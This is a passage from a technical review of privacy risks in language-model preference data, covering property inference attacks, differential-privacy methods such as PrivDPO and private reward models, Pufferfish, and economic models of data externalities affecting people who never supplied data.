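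The PropInfer team designed a defence for finished models in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). The defender picks a target proportion, such as 50% of texts about women, and has the model write a batch of texts. If 70% are about women, the defender builds preference pairs that rank a text about a man above one about a woman, then trains the model on them with DPO. A second version uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, to reward texts about the under-represented group. It measures the proportion again after each step and stops once it is close to the target.

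The first two columns of results below show errors in estimating gender from Llama 1 models trained on whole dialogues. A larger error means better protection. The last column comes from a separate test of usefulness, in which a Qwen2.5 model tuned on patient notes performed medical calculations.

| Defence | Generation attack | Word-frequency attack | Correct calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 37.4% |
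| Balanced training data | 13.9 | 13.4 | 34.9% |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 37.0% |

Fine-tuning had raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 17% to 37%, and the two alignment defences lowered it by less than one point. But the attacks learned little from this model even without a defence. Their estimates of the share of exercises that used a certain kidney-function formula were off by about 1 point, while always answering 5% would have been off by 1.3.

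The leak was serious on the doctor-patient dialogues, but the test of the models' usefulness there was poor. Huang and colleagues scored answers by their similarity to real doctors' answers. The defended and undefended fine-tuned models all scored 0.84, while the original model without fine-tuning scored 0.85. Because these scores show no benefit from fine-tuning, they can't be used to tell whether a defence preserves that benefit.

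The defence also left some information exposed. The word-frequency attack still had an error of only 7 or 8 points, compared with 13 for a constant guess. Under DPO, the generation attack's error of 17.4 was larger than that of a constant guess because the output tended to fall on the opposite side of 50% from the true share. An attacker who knew about the defence might be able to correct for this by reversing the estimate. In a test with new prompts, the word "his" became more common after DPO when the training data contained more women, while "her" still tracked the true share closely. The team did not test an attacker who applies the same defence to the shadow models and learns these new patterns.

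A defender must also decide in advance which proportions to hide. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could hide an imbalance that auditors should see.

### Which region did the answers come from?

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, studied data closer to people's preferences. They fine-tuned a language model on different regions' average answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion, gender roles and other subjects. They then acted as an attacker, trying to reconstruct those averages and work out which region a given record came from.

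In an invented example, region A's average answers to three questions are 8, 3 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and region B's are 4, 7 and 5. A record with the answers 7, 4 and 8 is much closer to region A's averages. An attacker who can recover both sets of averages from the model can infer that the record probably came from region A, even though the model never trained on that person's answers separately.

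The attacker has the tuned model's parameters but not its training data or any information from the training process. This is realistic for models with downloadable weights, but not for most commercial chatbots. Qi and colleagues report a high probability of identifying the source region and plot curves of correct against false identifications.

The demonstration is brief and omits the number of regions and the steps of the attack. It also doesn't compare the attack with calculating the regional averages directly and matching the record to them, which an attacker could do without the model. The survey's latest wave covers more than 129,000 people in 77 countries and societies, and anyone can download the data free without registering, according to the World Values Survey's 2020 announcement. Unless the attack beats this direct method, the model has added nothing to what was already public.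 Qi and colleagues leave attacks on individual respondents to later work. Their defence replaces some of the training answers with random ones.

### Do a reward model's opinions reveal its raters?

Someone could also try to identify the raters behind a reward model by checking whose opinions it favours. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score each possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores to percentages and compared them with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The models' scores most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education.

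A reward model's leanings are not enough to show what kind of people supplied its ratings, because it starts out as a language model and keeps some of that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored forms of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored forms of "Freedom" highest. The team then trained its own reward models on identical data and found that the difference persisted.

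An outsider would have to separate the raters' influence from the original model's, as the word-frequency attack is meant to do. This would require training reward models from the same starting point on data with known shares of each group. Neither study did this, so neither shows that an outsider can recover the make-up of a rater pool.

### When does a group-level leak harm people who gave no data?

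A published claim about a group can harm members who took no part in the research. A study of alcohol in Barrow, Alaska, begun in 1979, led to a description of the community as a "society of alcoholics". *Sobriety and alcohol use among rural Alaska Native elders* recounts that the findings appeared in the *New York Times* before they reached the community, and that widespread stigma against Alaska Native peoples followed.

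The study did not involve an AI model, and its faults contributed to the harm. The researchers used measures they had not validated for this population, neglected the historical and social context, and overgeneralised. The case suggests that even an inaccurate estimate can do harm. For example, someone who attacked a model trained on doctors' replies might announce that two-thirds of a clinic's patients were women when the true figure was 30%.

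A leak from a chatbot can have similar effects only if outsiders can connect the data with a recognisable group and they treat its members alike. Suppose an insurer estimates that 12% of the messages to a town clinic's chatbot concern depression and raises premiums for the whole town. Residents who have never used the chatbot would pay more. The insurer might also be wrong about them, because people who ask a clinic for help are not a random sample of the town. If the clinic had already published the same figure, the model would add little to the harm. Theories of group privacy address whether the group itself has been wronged, apart from any loss to its members.

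Developers sometimes want a model to learn a group's views. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), researchers tuned models on the most common answers that members of a group had given to Pew surveys, so that the models would represent the group. If the models' answers didn't reveal those views, the tuning would have failed.

*Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) explains why this kind of leak is hard to prevent. Suppose a shop trains a model to predict surfboard sales from the month. If sales peak in July, most customers probably live in the northern hemisphere. A more accurate model reveals this more clearly. The shop could leave the month out, but its predictions would be less accurate.

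A customer-service chatbot does not need to reveal its customers' typical income to answer their questions, so a developer may be able to hide that figure without making the answers much worse. Preference data is harder to protect because the sensitive fact can be the preference itself. If members of a religious minority rate answers about abortion, a developer may be able to hide what share of the raters they were, but a model that gives members of that minority the answers they tend to prefer will still reveal those answers to outsiders.

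## Does differential privacy protect people who gave no feedback?

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one unit of data can change the outcome of training, usually by adding random noise. It can protect someone who gave no feedback, such as the sister with Huntington's disease, if everything the dataset contains about her falls within one protected unit. The protection weakens as more users mention the same person, and it does very little to prevent predictions about inferred persons.

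### One choice, one record or one user

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single unit, and a training process M that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of models it could produce,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the unit as without it, apart from a small allowance δ, which might be one in a billion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular unit was in the training data. Leaving δ aside, nothing they do with the finished model can justify a belief above 2.7%, whatever else they know. Each use of the data adds to ε, so two training runs at ε = 1 give a combined ε of 2.

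Engineers usually train a neural network with differential privacy by altering its gradients. A gradient is the list of changes to the model's parameters that would improve its performance on an example. Engineers cap the size of each example's gradient, which they call clipping, and add random noise to the average.

The definition doesn't specify what unit of data to protect. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) argued that protecting single examples is not enough for language, because one person may type the same sensitive phrase many times, so they protected all of a user's text together. With 763,430 users and an ε of 4.6, their model predicted the next word correctly 17.5% of the time, the same as a model trained without noise, but it needed about 60 times as much computation.

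Preference data allows a narrower unit as well, the choice between two answers:

| Protected unit | How D and D′ differ | What the guarantee limits for the sister |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | The user picked A instead of B | Nothing, since her diagnosis is in both datasets |
| One record | The prompt, both answers and the choice | What the model reveals from that conversation |
| One user | Everything the user wrote and rated | What the model reveals from all her sibling's conversations |

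A company could advertise ε = 1 for any of these units, so the number means little unless the unit is stated. Protecting all of each user's data together also helps the sister, even though she isn't a user. If her sibling is the only user who mentions her, the company's model must be hard to tell apart from one trained without the sibling's data, and therefore without any mention of her diagnosis.

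### Flipping some of the choices

Research on preference data, including *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, has often protected only the choice, an approach called label privacy. The simplest method is randomized response, which survey researchers have used since the 1960s. It keeps the true choice with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and reverses it otherwise. At ε = 1 it keeps the true choice 73% of the time. If the user's record shows B, the user may really have picked A. The rater's own device can do the flipping, in which case even the company never sees the true choice.

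Flipping makes the data less informative. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* proves a bound on the error for a simple reward model that adds up weighted features. Flipping multiplies the bound's main term by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 2.2 at ε = 1. Because that term falls with the square root of the number of choices, a company would then need roughly 4.7 times as many choices to match the bound without flipping.

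The flipping hides what one rater chose but preserves what similar raters tend to choose. If 70% of raters prefer B, about 59% of the altered records will show B. Anyone who knows ε can estimate the original 70% from that 59%, and with thousands of raters the estimate will be close.

### PrivDPO adds noise along a single line

In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues published PrivDPO, a version of DPO that protects the rater's choice between two answers during training. Reversing a choice changes DPO's gradient only along one direction. Let v be the direction in which the model's parameters move to make answer B more likely relative to answer A, and let ψ be the probability, according to the model's implied reward, that the rater prefers A. If the rater picked B, DPO moves the parameters along v by an amount proportional to ψ. If the rater had picked A, DPO would move them the opposite way by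 an amount proportional to 1 − ψ.

Both steps lie on the same line, and the prompt and answers alone determine that line. Noise in any of the model's billions of other directions would hide nothing about the choice. PrivDPO therefore randomizes only the distance along v, by replacing ψ with

$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases} \psi + \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

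Suppose ψ is 0.4 and ε is 1. PrivDPO uses 0.98 with 73% probability and −1.18 with 27% probability, for an average of 0.4. If the user had picked A, the same two values would have been possible, with the probabilities swapped. Someone who sees the step therefore can't be sure which answer the user chose. Over a batch of 64 examples, much of the noise cancels out.

Randomized response can produce exactly the same steps as PrivDPO. If a developer randomly flips choices and then trains with the corrected loss function from *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, the result is PrivDPO's two values multiplied by a constant. Jiang and colleagues compared PrivDPO with randomized response without this correction, so PrivDPO's lead in the table below shows the benefit of correcting for the flips, which a developer could also get with randomized response.

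The table gives results at ε = 1 on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful answer. Each figure is the share of held-out pairs for which the model's implied reward was higher for the answer people chose.

| Model | Randomized response, uncorrected | PrivDPO | DPO without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
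| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Protecting the whole record hurt performance much more. When Jiang and colleagues clipped the full gradient and added noise to it, the Qwen model reached only 55%, even at the weak privacy setting of ε = 16, and training took six times as long.

They also ran PrivDPO on larger Qwen models at the stricter setting of ε = 0.5. Accuracy was 59.4% with 3 billion parameters, 63.2% with 7 billion, 65.6% with 14 billion and 65.2% with 32 billion. The method runs at that scale, but they reported no noise-free DPO results for the larger models, so it is unclear how much privacy reduces accuracy there. On the three small models, GPT-4.1 chose PrivDPO's answers over ordinary DPO's in 40% to 49% of comparisons at ε = 0.5. Most of the results come from a single training run.

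To test whether an outsider could recover the choices, the team gave an attacker a prompt and its two answers. The attacker guessed that the rater had preferred whichever answer had gained more probability relative to the original model. Some of these guesses will be right because people often like similar answers, so the team measured how much tuning improved the guesses on training pairs and subtracted the improvement on pairs outside the training data. With ordinary DPO, the difference was 7 to 10 percentage points across three datasets. With PrivDPO, it was below 1 point at ε = 0.5 and about 1 point or less at ε = 1.

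None of this protects the sister. PrivDPO assumes that prompts and answers are not sensitive, and Jiang and colleagues state that protecting the choice is not enough when they are. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred answers before DPO. Because that would reveal the choices, PrivDPO fine-tunes on both answers equally, without noise. If both answers repeat the sister's diagnosis, the model trains on it twice.

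The guarantee for raters is also limited because it covers only one choice at a time. If a rater makes 100 choices, each with ε = 1, the combined ε is 100 in the worst case. Jiang and colleagues leave protecting all of a rater's choices together to future work.

### Putting the noise in the reward model

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (March 2026) describes a method that protects each whole record as a unit, including the prompt and answers, because the prompt could identify the person who wrote it. Its example is a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about treatment for Parkinson's disease.

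The method adds noise while training a reward model and leaves the language model unchanged. A frozen two-billion-parameter copy of Google's Gemma produces an embedding of each prompt and answer, and only the final scoring layer is trained. If every embedding vector has length at most L, no record can produce a gradient larger than 2L. Engineers can add enough noise to cover that maximum and rarely need to clip gradients. DPO's gradients have no such maximum because computing them involves dividing by an answer's probability, which can be close to zero. They therefore need heavy clipping, which distorts what the model learns.

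The chatbot writes several answers to each new question, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The same privacy guarantee covers anything a developer does with the private reward model, as long as nobody goes back to the original records. This setup would work well for the sister because the language model that writes the answers never trains on her sibling's conversation, so it can't have memorized her diagnosis from there.

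The team used 32,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH for training and 8,000 for testing. The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen:

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| DPO with noise | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| RLHF with noise in both stages | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The comparison is probably biased towards the private reward model. The researchers scored the other two methods by the total probability of each answer's text, which tends to favour short answers. DPO's implied reward would have corrected for this by comparing the tuned model with the original. The table also has no reward model trained without noise, so it doesn't show how much the noise reduced accuracy.

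The theory suggests that the cost was small. For n records, a reward model with d adjustable numbers and a fixed limit on how far the chatbot may move from the original, the shortfall from the best achievable result is at most about

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n^{2}\varepsilon^{2}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The noise is responsible for only the second term. With 32,000 records and ε = 0.5, that term is 8,000 times smaller than the first. This fits the nearly flat accuracy in the table, which the researchers attribute to the frozen language model.

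One of the paper's examples involves a person mentioned in a conversation from the dataset. A user asks for the home address of a company's chief executive, receives an address and an email address, and then asks for a phone number. The rater preferred a refusal. When the private reward model chose from two or four candidate answers, it picked one with an invented phone number. With eight or more, it picked a refusal. Differential privacy limits what the reward model reveals about that record, but it does not stop a language model from inventing a number or repeating a real one from its earlier training.

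### Carol and the 20 users

Suppose a company protects all of each user's data at ε = 1, and a woman named Carol appears in the chats of 20 users. Each user still has the full guarantee, but hiding everything about Carol is harder because it requires hiding what all 20 users wrote about her. Removing one user's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. For all 20 users together, that limit rises to about 485 million, which corresponds to ε = 20.

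Suppose an acquaintance thinks there is a 1% chance that the chats reveal that Carol has Huntington's. The table gives the highest probability that seeing the finished model could justify, again ignoring δ.

| Users who mention the diagnosis | Combined ε | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | More than 99.99% |

The allowance δ grows too. If it is one in a billion for each user, it can reach about 0.28 for all 20.

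These bounds describe the worst case, and a model trained this way might reveal nothing about Carol. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that actual leakage is usually below what the mathematics allows. But Carol no longer has the guarantee of ε = 1. To restore it, the company would have to protect each user at ε = 0.05, a level at which randomized response would keep the true choice only 51% of the time. The company would also need to know that at most 20 users mention her.

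Carol's situation illustrates the main objection that Brown and colleagues raise to differential privacy for language data. The method needs units with clear borders, but people share secrets across them. In their example, Alice tells Bob by text message that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's replies about the divorce. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves the one between Bob and Charlie, in which Alice took no part. Brown and colleagues also found an email in which an employee of the energy company Enron sent his wife's social security number to a colleague, so her private information was in his data.

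They add that a secret doesn't become less sensitive because more people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for over a year before publication. Their secret was highly confidential, but differential privacy would have given it almost no formal protection. Ideally, the protected unit would be the secret itself, wherever it appears. But someone would then have to find every passage that refers to it, and differential privacy is attractive partly because it avoids that task.

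Brown and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics, and they agree that training with differential privacy is better for users than training without it. But they conclude that developers should train language models on text people wrote for the public, and adapt them to private data only for the user it came from. For preference data, this would exclude most rated chats and leave mainly commissioned or public prompts.

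The objection matters more when more users mention the same person. If only one user mentions a sister, user-level protection gives her most of the privacy that Brown and colleagues want. It gives much less to a teacher whose pupils and colleagues all ask chatbots about her illness. The chat-log studies discussed earlier did not count how many users mention the same private person, so it is hard to know which situation is more common.

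### Conclusions that don't need your data

Differential privacy limits the difference between a model trained with someone's data and one trained without it. The 65-year-old newcomer supplied no data, so the two models are identical, and he has a perfect guarantee even if training adds no noise. But the company can still predict his preferences from other people's ratings.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, proved that this goal is unattainable in general, and that a database can compromise the privacy even of people who are not in it. Suppose a man's friends know he is ten centimetres shorter than the average man in his town. If the town publishes that average, they can work out his height, whether or not anyone measured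 him. Dwork therefore proposed differential privacy, which limits only the additional risk that comes from taking part.

The standard example is a study showing that smoking causes cancer. In Dwork's (2011) version, a smoker named Mary pays more for insurance because of the finding. Her premiums would have risen whether or not her data was in the study, so her participation did not cause the harm. She also benefits, because the finding leads her to join a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy permits this kind of conclusion, without which the study would be useless.

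PrivDPO's results show the same thing for preferences. On the Qwen model at ε = 1, the noise reduced accuracy on held-out choices only from 64.8% to 63.6%. This small loss is good for the developer, but it also means that a model with strong formal protection predicts the choices of people who never shared their preferences almost as well as an unprotected one. The test of whether an attacker could recover choices excludes these predictions by design, because it subtracts whatever the model has learned about people in general.

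Critics argue that inferences about one person from similar people's data can be too accurate to ignore. Han and Wang study these inferences in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* and point out that differential privacy assumes they are not a violation. Suppose 500 raters resemble a newcomer who gave no feedback, and 475 of them prefer answers like B. A company could publish that count at ε = 1 by adding noise that typically changes it by about 1. An observer would still conclude that the newcomer has about a 95% chance of preferring B.

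Defenders of differential privacy reply that a definition of privacy that forbade such conclusions would forbid learning. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a 2021 response by experts to a paper about the US census, states this position in its title. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that if privacy meant a release must not change anyone's beliefs about you, all new general knowledge would count as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy avoids this problem by comparing the release with one made without your data.

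The argument answers only part of Brown and colleagues' objection, and neither work is a reply to them. Almost any large sample of smokers would show that smoking causes cancer, but the fact that Carol has Huntington's is in the data only because 20 particular people wrote about her. Differential privacy treats both as conclusions that don't depend on any one user's data, yet only the link between smoking and cancer is general knowledge. The defence is therefore much more convincing for predictions about the newcomer than for disclosures about Carol. Even for the newcomer, it shows only that a useful model must allow some inferences. It doesn't settle whether a company should be free to use a particular one against him.

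### Definitions for correlated data

Some researchers have designed privacy definitions that take account of links between people's data. The best known is Pufferfish, a framework that Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published in 2014. A developer who uses it specifies which facts to hide, which alternatives an observer should be unable to tell apart, and a set of assumptions about how the data arises. For any two such alternatives s₁ and s₂, any of the assumed data distributions θ and any output w, the training process M must satisfy

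$$\Pr[M(X) = w \mid s_1, \theta] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X) = w \mid s_2, \theta]$$

where X is the dataset. The same must hold with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. Jiang and colleagues adapt a proof from Pufferfish to show that PrivDPO can change an observer's odds about a choice by at most a factor of e^ε.

For Carol, s₁ could be that she has Huntington's and s₂ that she doesn't. Under a θ in which 20 users would discuss her illness if she had it, the model must come out nearly the same whether or not they do. This gives her the protection the user-level guarantee lacks. But the company has to identify her secret in advance and estimate how many people would mention it, which is the difficulty Brown and colleagues describe. If 50 people mention it instead of 20, the guarantee may fail. If the company allows for every conceivable link between people's data, the noise will leave nothing useful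 to learn. If it assumes that people's data is unrelated, Pufferfish can reduce to ordinary differential privacy.

Pufferfish could also cover the newcomer, with s₁ and s₂ as his preference for B or for A. The result depends on what the observer already knows under θ. If the observer knows how often people like the newcomer prefer B, he learns nothing new from a model that reveals the same pattern, so Pufferfish allows it. If the observer doesn't know, the developer has to hide the pattern, as the World Values Survey study tried to do for regions, which makes the reward model less useful. Traits that the model doesn't need, such as the newcomer's religion, are easier to hide. Economists have proposed something similar for data markets, where an intermediary would remove correlations between people's data before selling it.

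## Why can individually sensible choices release too much information?

A data externality is the gain or loss that one person's data sharing causes for someone else. People deciding whether to share usually weigh what they get in return against their own loss of privacy. They have little reason to count the loss to others who resemble them, so individually reasonable decisions can leave them all worse off.

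*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known model of the problem, in which a platform buys data from its users. Chatbot companies rarely pay ordinary users for ratings, so the model needs some changes before it applies to feedback, but it shows how the problem starts.

### A market with two people

Each person in the model has a type, which is a number the buyer wants to know, such as how strongly the person believes patients should decide who hears about their illness. Types follow a bell curve around zero, and two people's types can be correlated. A person's data is their type plus random noise with a variance of 1.

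The buyer uses all the data it has to guess each person's type. The leaked information about person i is the amount by which the data reduces the expected squared error of that guess:

$$I_i = \sigma_i^2 - \mathbb{E}\left[(X_i - \hat{x}_i)^2\right]$$

X_i is the type, x̂_i is the buyer's best guess, and σ_i² is the variance of the type, which is also the expected error when the buyer has no data. Each unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the person v_i, the value they place on privacy. Payments only move money between the two sides, so the total change in welfare is

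$$\sum_i (1 - v_i)\, I_i$$

A leak about someone raises total welfare if that person's v is below 1 and lowers it if v is above 1.

Suppose Dan and Erin have types with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Dan values his privacy at 0.5 and Erin values hers at 3. Dan's data halves the buyer's error about him, so it leaks 0.5. He values this loss at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the buyer offers him that amount. The same data leaks 0.9² ÷ 2 = 0.405 about Erin.

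| | Value of information gained | Payment | Privacy cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0.905 | −0.25 | – | +0.655 |
| Dan | – | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Erin | – | 0 | −1.215 | −1.215 |

The leak about Dan adds 0.25 to total welfare and the leak about Erin subtracts 2 × 0.405 = 0.81, for a total of −0.56. Erin receives nothing because the buyer doesn't make her an offer. She would want more for her data than the buyer would gain from it.

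### Why a low price is weak evidence

If Erin's type were unrelated to Dan's, her own data would leak 0.5 about her. After Dan has sold, the buyer can already guess her type fairly well, and her data would leak only a further

$$\frac{(1 - 0.405)^2}{2 - 0.405} = 0.222$$

Keeping her data to herself now protects her less than half as much as it would have done without the correlation.

This also lowers the price at which she would sell. Suppose Erin valued her privacy at 2 instead of 3. If her data were uncorrelated with Dan's, she would ask for 1, and the buyer would refuse because the information would be worth only half that to them. With the correlation, she will accept 0.44 if Dan is selling. The buyer will pay this, partly because Erin's data reveals more about Dan and so lowers his price from 0.25 to 0.11.

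The two sales together reduce total welfare by 0.31, leaving Dan 0.20 and Erin 0.81 worse off than if neither had sold. An economist who overlooked the correlation would divide 0.44 by 0.5, conclude that Erin values her privacy at 0.89, less than the buyer values the information, and judge her sale efficient. Neither Dan nor Erin can avoid the loss by refusing alone, which is the economic case for bargaining over data collectively.

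Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the price of each person's data never rises as more people share theirs. People who give up their data for a price near zero may therefore care a great deal about privacy or very little.

### When would closing the market help?

The market works well in this model if everyone with a v above 1 is uncorrelated with everyone else. Otherwise it can do more harm than good. Acemoglu and colleagues show that closing it raises total welfare whenever

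$$\sum_{v_i > 1} (v_i - 1)\, I_i(\text{low}) \;>\; \sum_{v_i \le 1} (1 - v_i)\, I_i(\text{all})$$

The left side is the smallest loss the market can cause to people who value privacy highly, since it includes only what leaks about them when the low-value people share. The right side is the largest possible gain from information about the low-value people, calculated as if everyone shared. For Dan and Erin, with her v back at 3, the two sides are 0.81 and 0.31. The condition is stricter than necessary, since an exact calculation for these two shows that closing the market helps at any correlation above 0.5.

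In larger groups, weaker correlations can be enough for the market to do net harm. Another of the model's examples has two communities of ten people, with a correlation of 0.05 between types within each community. If members of the first community value privacy at 0.9 and members of the second value it at 3, the market does net harm once the correlation between the communities exceeds about 0.08. At that point the sales have reduced the buyer's error about each member of the second community by only about 2.5%.

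That result depends heavily on sellers valuing their privacy at 0.9, so a leak about a seller adds only 0.1 to welfare per unit. If they valued it at 0.5, the market would do net good at every mathematically possible correlation between the two communities. Whether a real market does harm therefore depends on how much people value their privacy, and market prices are a poor guide to that.

Competition doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when two platforms compete for users, the outcome can be worse than under a monopoly. Some users may choose a different platform to avoid other users' data revealing information about them, and everyone then loses the benefits of being on the same platform.

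### Taxes and an intermediary

A government could tax each sale according to the harm it does to others. The buyer makes 0.655 from Dan's data, so any tax above that would stop the purchase. Data that harms nobody would not be taxed. In the model, taxes like this produce the best possible outcome. But the government would have to know how much each person values privacy and how closely everyone's types are related. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this impractical.

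A uniform tax requires less knowledge but can stop the wrong sales. Imagine three more sellers who value privacy at 0.5, like Dan, but whose types are unrelated to anyone else's. Each of their sales earns the buyer 0.25 and harms nobody. A tax of 0.3 would stop all three sales but not Dan's, because data that exposes two people is more profitable than data that exposes one. A tax of 0.7 would stop all four, and total welfare would fall from 0.19 to 0. A high uniform tax is sure to help only if the market as a whole does net harm.

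Acemoglu and colleagues prefer to have a trusted intermediary collect everyone's data and remove the correlations before passing any of it on. If S is the list of everyone's data and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances between their types, the intermediary computes

$$\tilde{S} = \Sigma^{-1} S$$

and gives the buyer only the entries of people who agreed to sell. Dan's entry is proportional to his data minus 0.9 times Erin's, and it reveals nothing about Erin.

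For Dan and Erin, the transformation reduces the leak about Dan from 0.5 to about 0.018, contrary to their claim that it leaves the leak unchanged. No method could do much better, because 81% of the variation in Dan's type is shared with Erin's, and data that reveals nothing about her can leak at most 0.19 about him. Total welfare would be 0.009, far better than −0.56 but hardly better than closing the market.

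The same difficulty would arise with preference data, because removing the overlap between people's tastes would remove most of what a reward model learns. The method therefore suits only traits the model doesn't need. Even then, Erin could hide her data from the buyer only by giving it to the intermediary.

### A veto over inferences

Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest letting each person decide whether a company may use other people's data to make decisions about that person. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) models such a rule. In the model, a retailer tells an insurer something about one customer, and the insurer uses it to set prices for similar customers who had no part in the exchange.

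In Sun's example, a policy is worth either 3 or 1 to each customer. The insurer charges 3 if it thinks the chance that a customer values the policy at 3 is above one-third, and otherwise charges 1. One customer starts just below that threshold, at 31%, and pays 1. The retailer's information has a 25% chance of raising the insurer's estimate to 37.5%, which would triple her price. Another customer starts just above the threshold, at 35%, and the information may lower his price.

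Each of the two customers can forbid the insurer to use the information in setting that customer's price. The first forbids it, and the second allows it. The total gain, counting both customers and the insurer's profit from them, is 0.50, compared with 0.35 with no rule and 0 if the law bans the practice. The veto does better than a ban because it keeps the uses that help people.

Customers in the model know how the insurer rates them and how closely they resemble the retailer's customer, but the 65-year-old newcomer doesn't know which raters he resembles or that a company has grouped him with them. The rule would also need enforcement, because the insurer profits from using the information even when the customer loses.

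*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this economic research to AI and likewise concludes that safeguards must target inferences. It recommends forbidding certain uses, collecting less of the data that makes the inferences possible, or using differential privacy. The first two could help the newcomer, but differential privacy does little for someone who has supplied no data.

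### When other people's data helps you

Other people's data can also help you. In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2021) model consumers who have only a rough idea of how much they want a product. An intermediary pays them for their estimates and shares the pooled data with all of them and the seller. Consumers benefit from learning more about what they want, but they are hurt by the seller learning how much it can charge.

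Let G be the share of the variation in a consumer's true wants that a set of data explains. The effect on one consumer of everyone else's sharing is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[G(\text{all}) - G(\text{own})\right] - \tfrac{3}{8}\, G(\text{others})$$

The first term is the benefit of learning from other people's data. The second is the loss from what the seller can infer about the consumer without her data.

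Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on what people have in common. Suppose the market is very large and the noise in each consumer's estimate has the same variance as the wants themselves, so a consumer's own estimate explains half the variation in wants.

- If everyone has the same taste but makes independent mistakes, the other estimates reveal that taste completely. The seller can then price accurately for a consumer who shared nothing. The effect on her is ¼ − ⅜ = −⅛.
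- If tastes are unrelated but everyone makes the same mistake, the other estimates tell the seller nothing about her. She can use them to work out the common mistake and correct her own estimate. The effect is +¼.

Even when consumers share tastes, they gain overall if the noise variance is more than three times the variance in tastes, because they learn so much from one another.

Markets can produce too little data as well as too much. In the case of the shared mistake, pooling the data can help consumers, but the intermediary cannot profit from it. Each person's data is essential for learning about that person, so the intermediary has to pay full price for it.

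When consumers share tastes, by contrast, Bergemann and colleagues show that the payment to each consumer for their data falls towards zero as the market grows, provided the data is anonymous and consumers' mistakes are independent. The total paid to all consumers stays below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's profit keeps rising with the number of consumers. If the data identifies people and their tastes are partly individual, payments do not fall to zero, because each person still has something unique to sell. A reward model trained on pooled ratings resembles the anonymous case. In the Community Alignment test, strangers' ratings predicted people's choices almost as well as their own group's did, which suggests that a single rater adds very little.

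### Ratings also improve the model

The newcomer gets better answers because other people rated theirs. This benefit can be added to Dan and Erin's case. Let each unit of leaked information also be worth b to the person it describes, in the form of a more helpful chatbot. Total welfare becomes

$$0.5\,(1 + b - 0.5) + 0.405\,(1 + b - 3)$$

At b = 0 this is the original −0.56, and it turns positive once b exceeds about 0.62. At b = 1 it is 0.35, but Erin still loses 0.81 because a better chatbot makes up for only a third of her loss of privacy. A company could then truthfully say that the ratings did more good than harm overall, even though they harmed Erin.

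The sister with Huntington's disease is in a worse position than Erin. If she doesn't use the chatbot, b is zero for her, no matter how much its advice improves for others.

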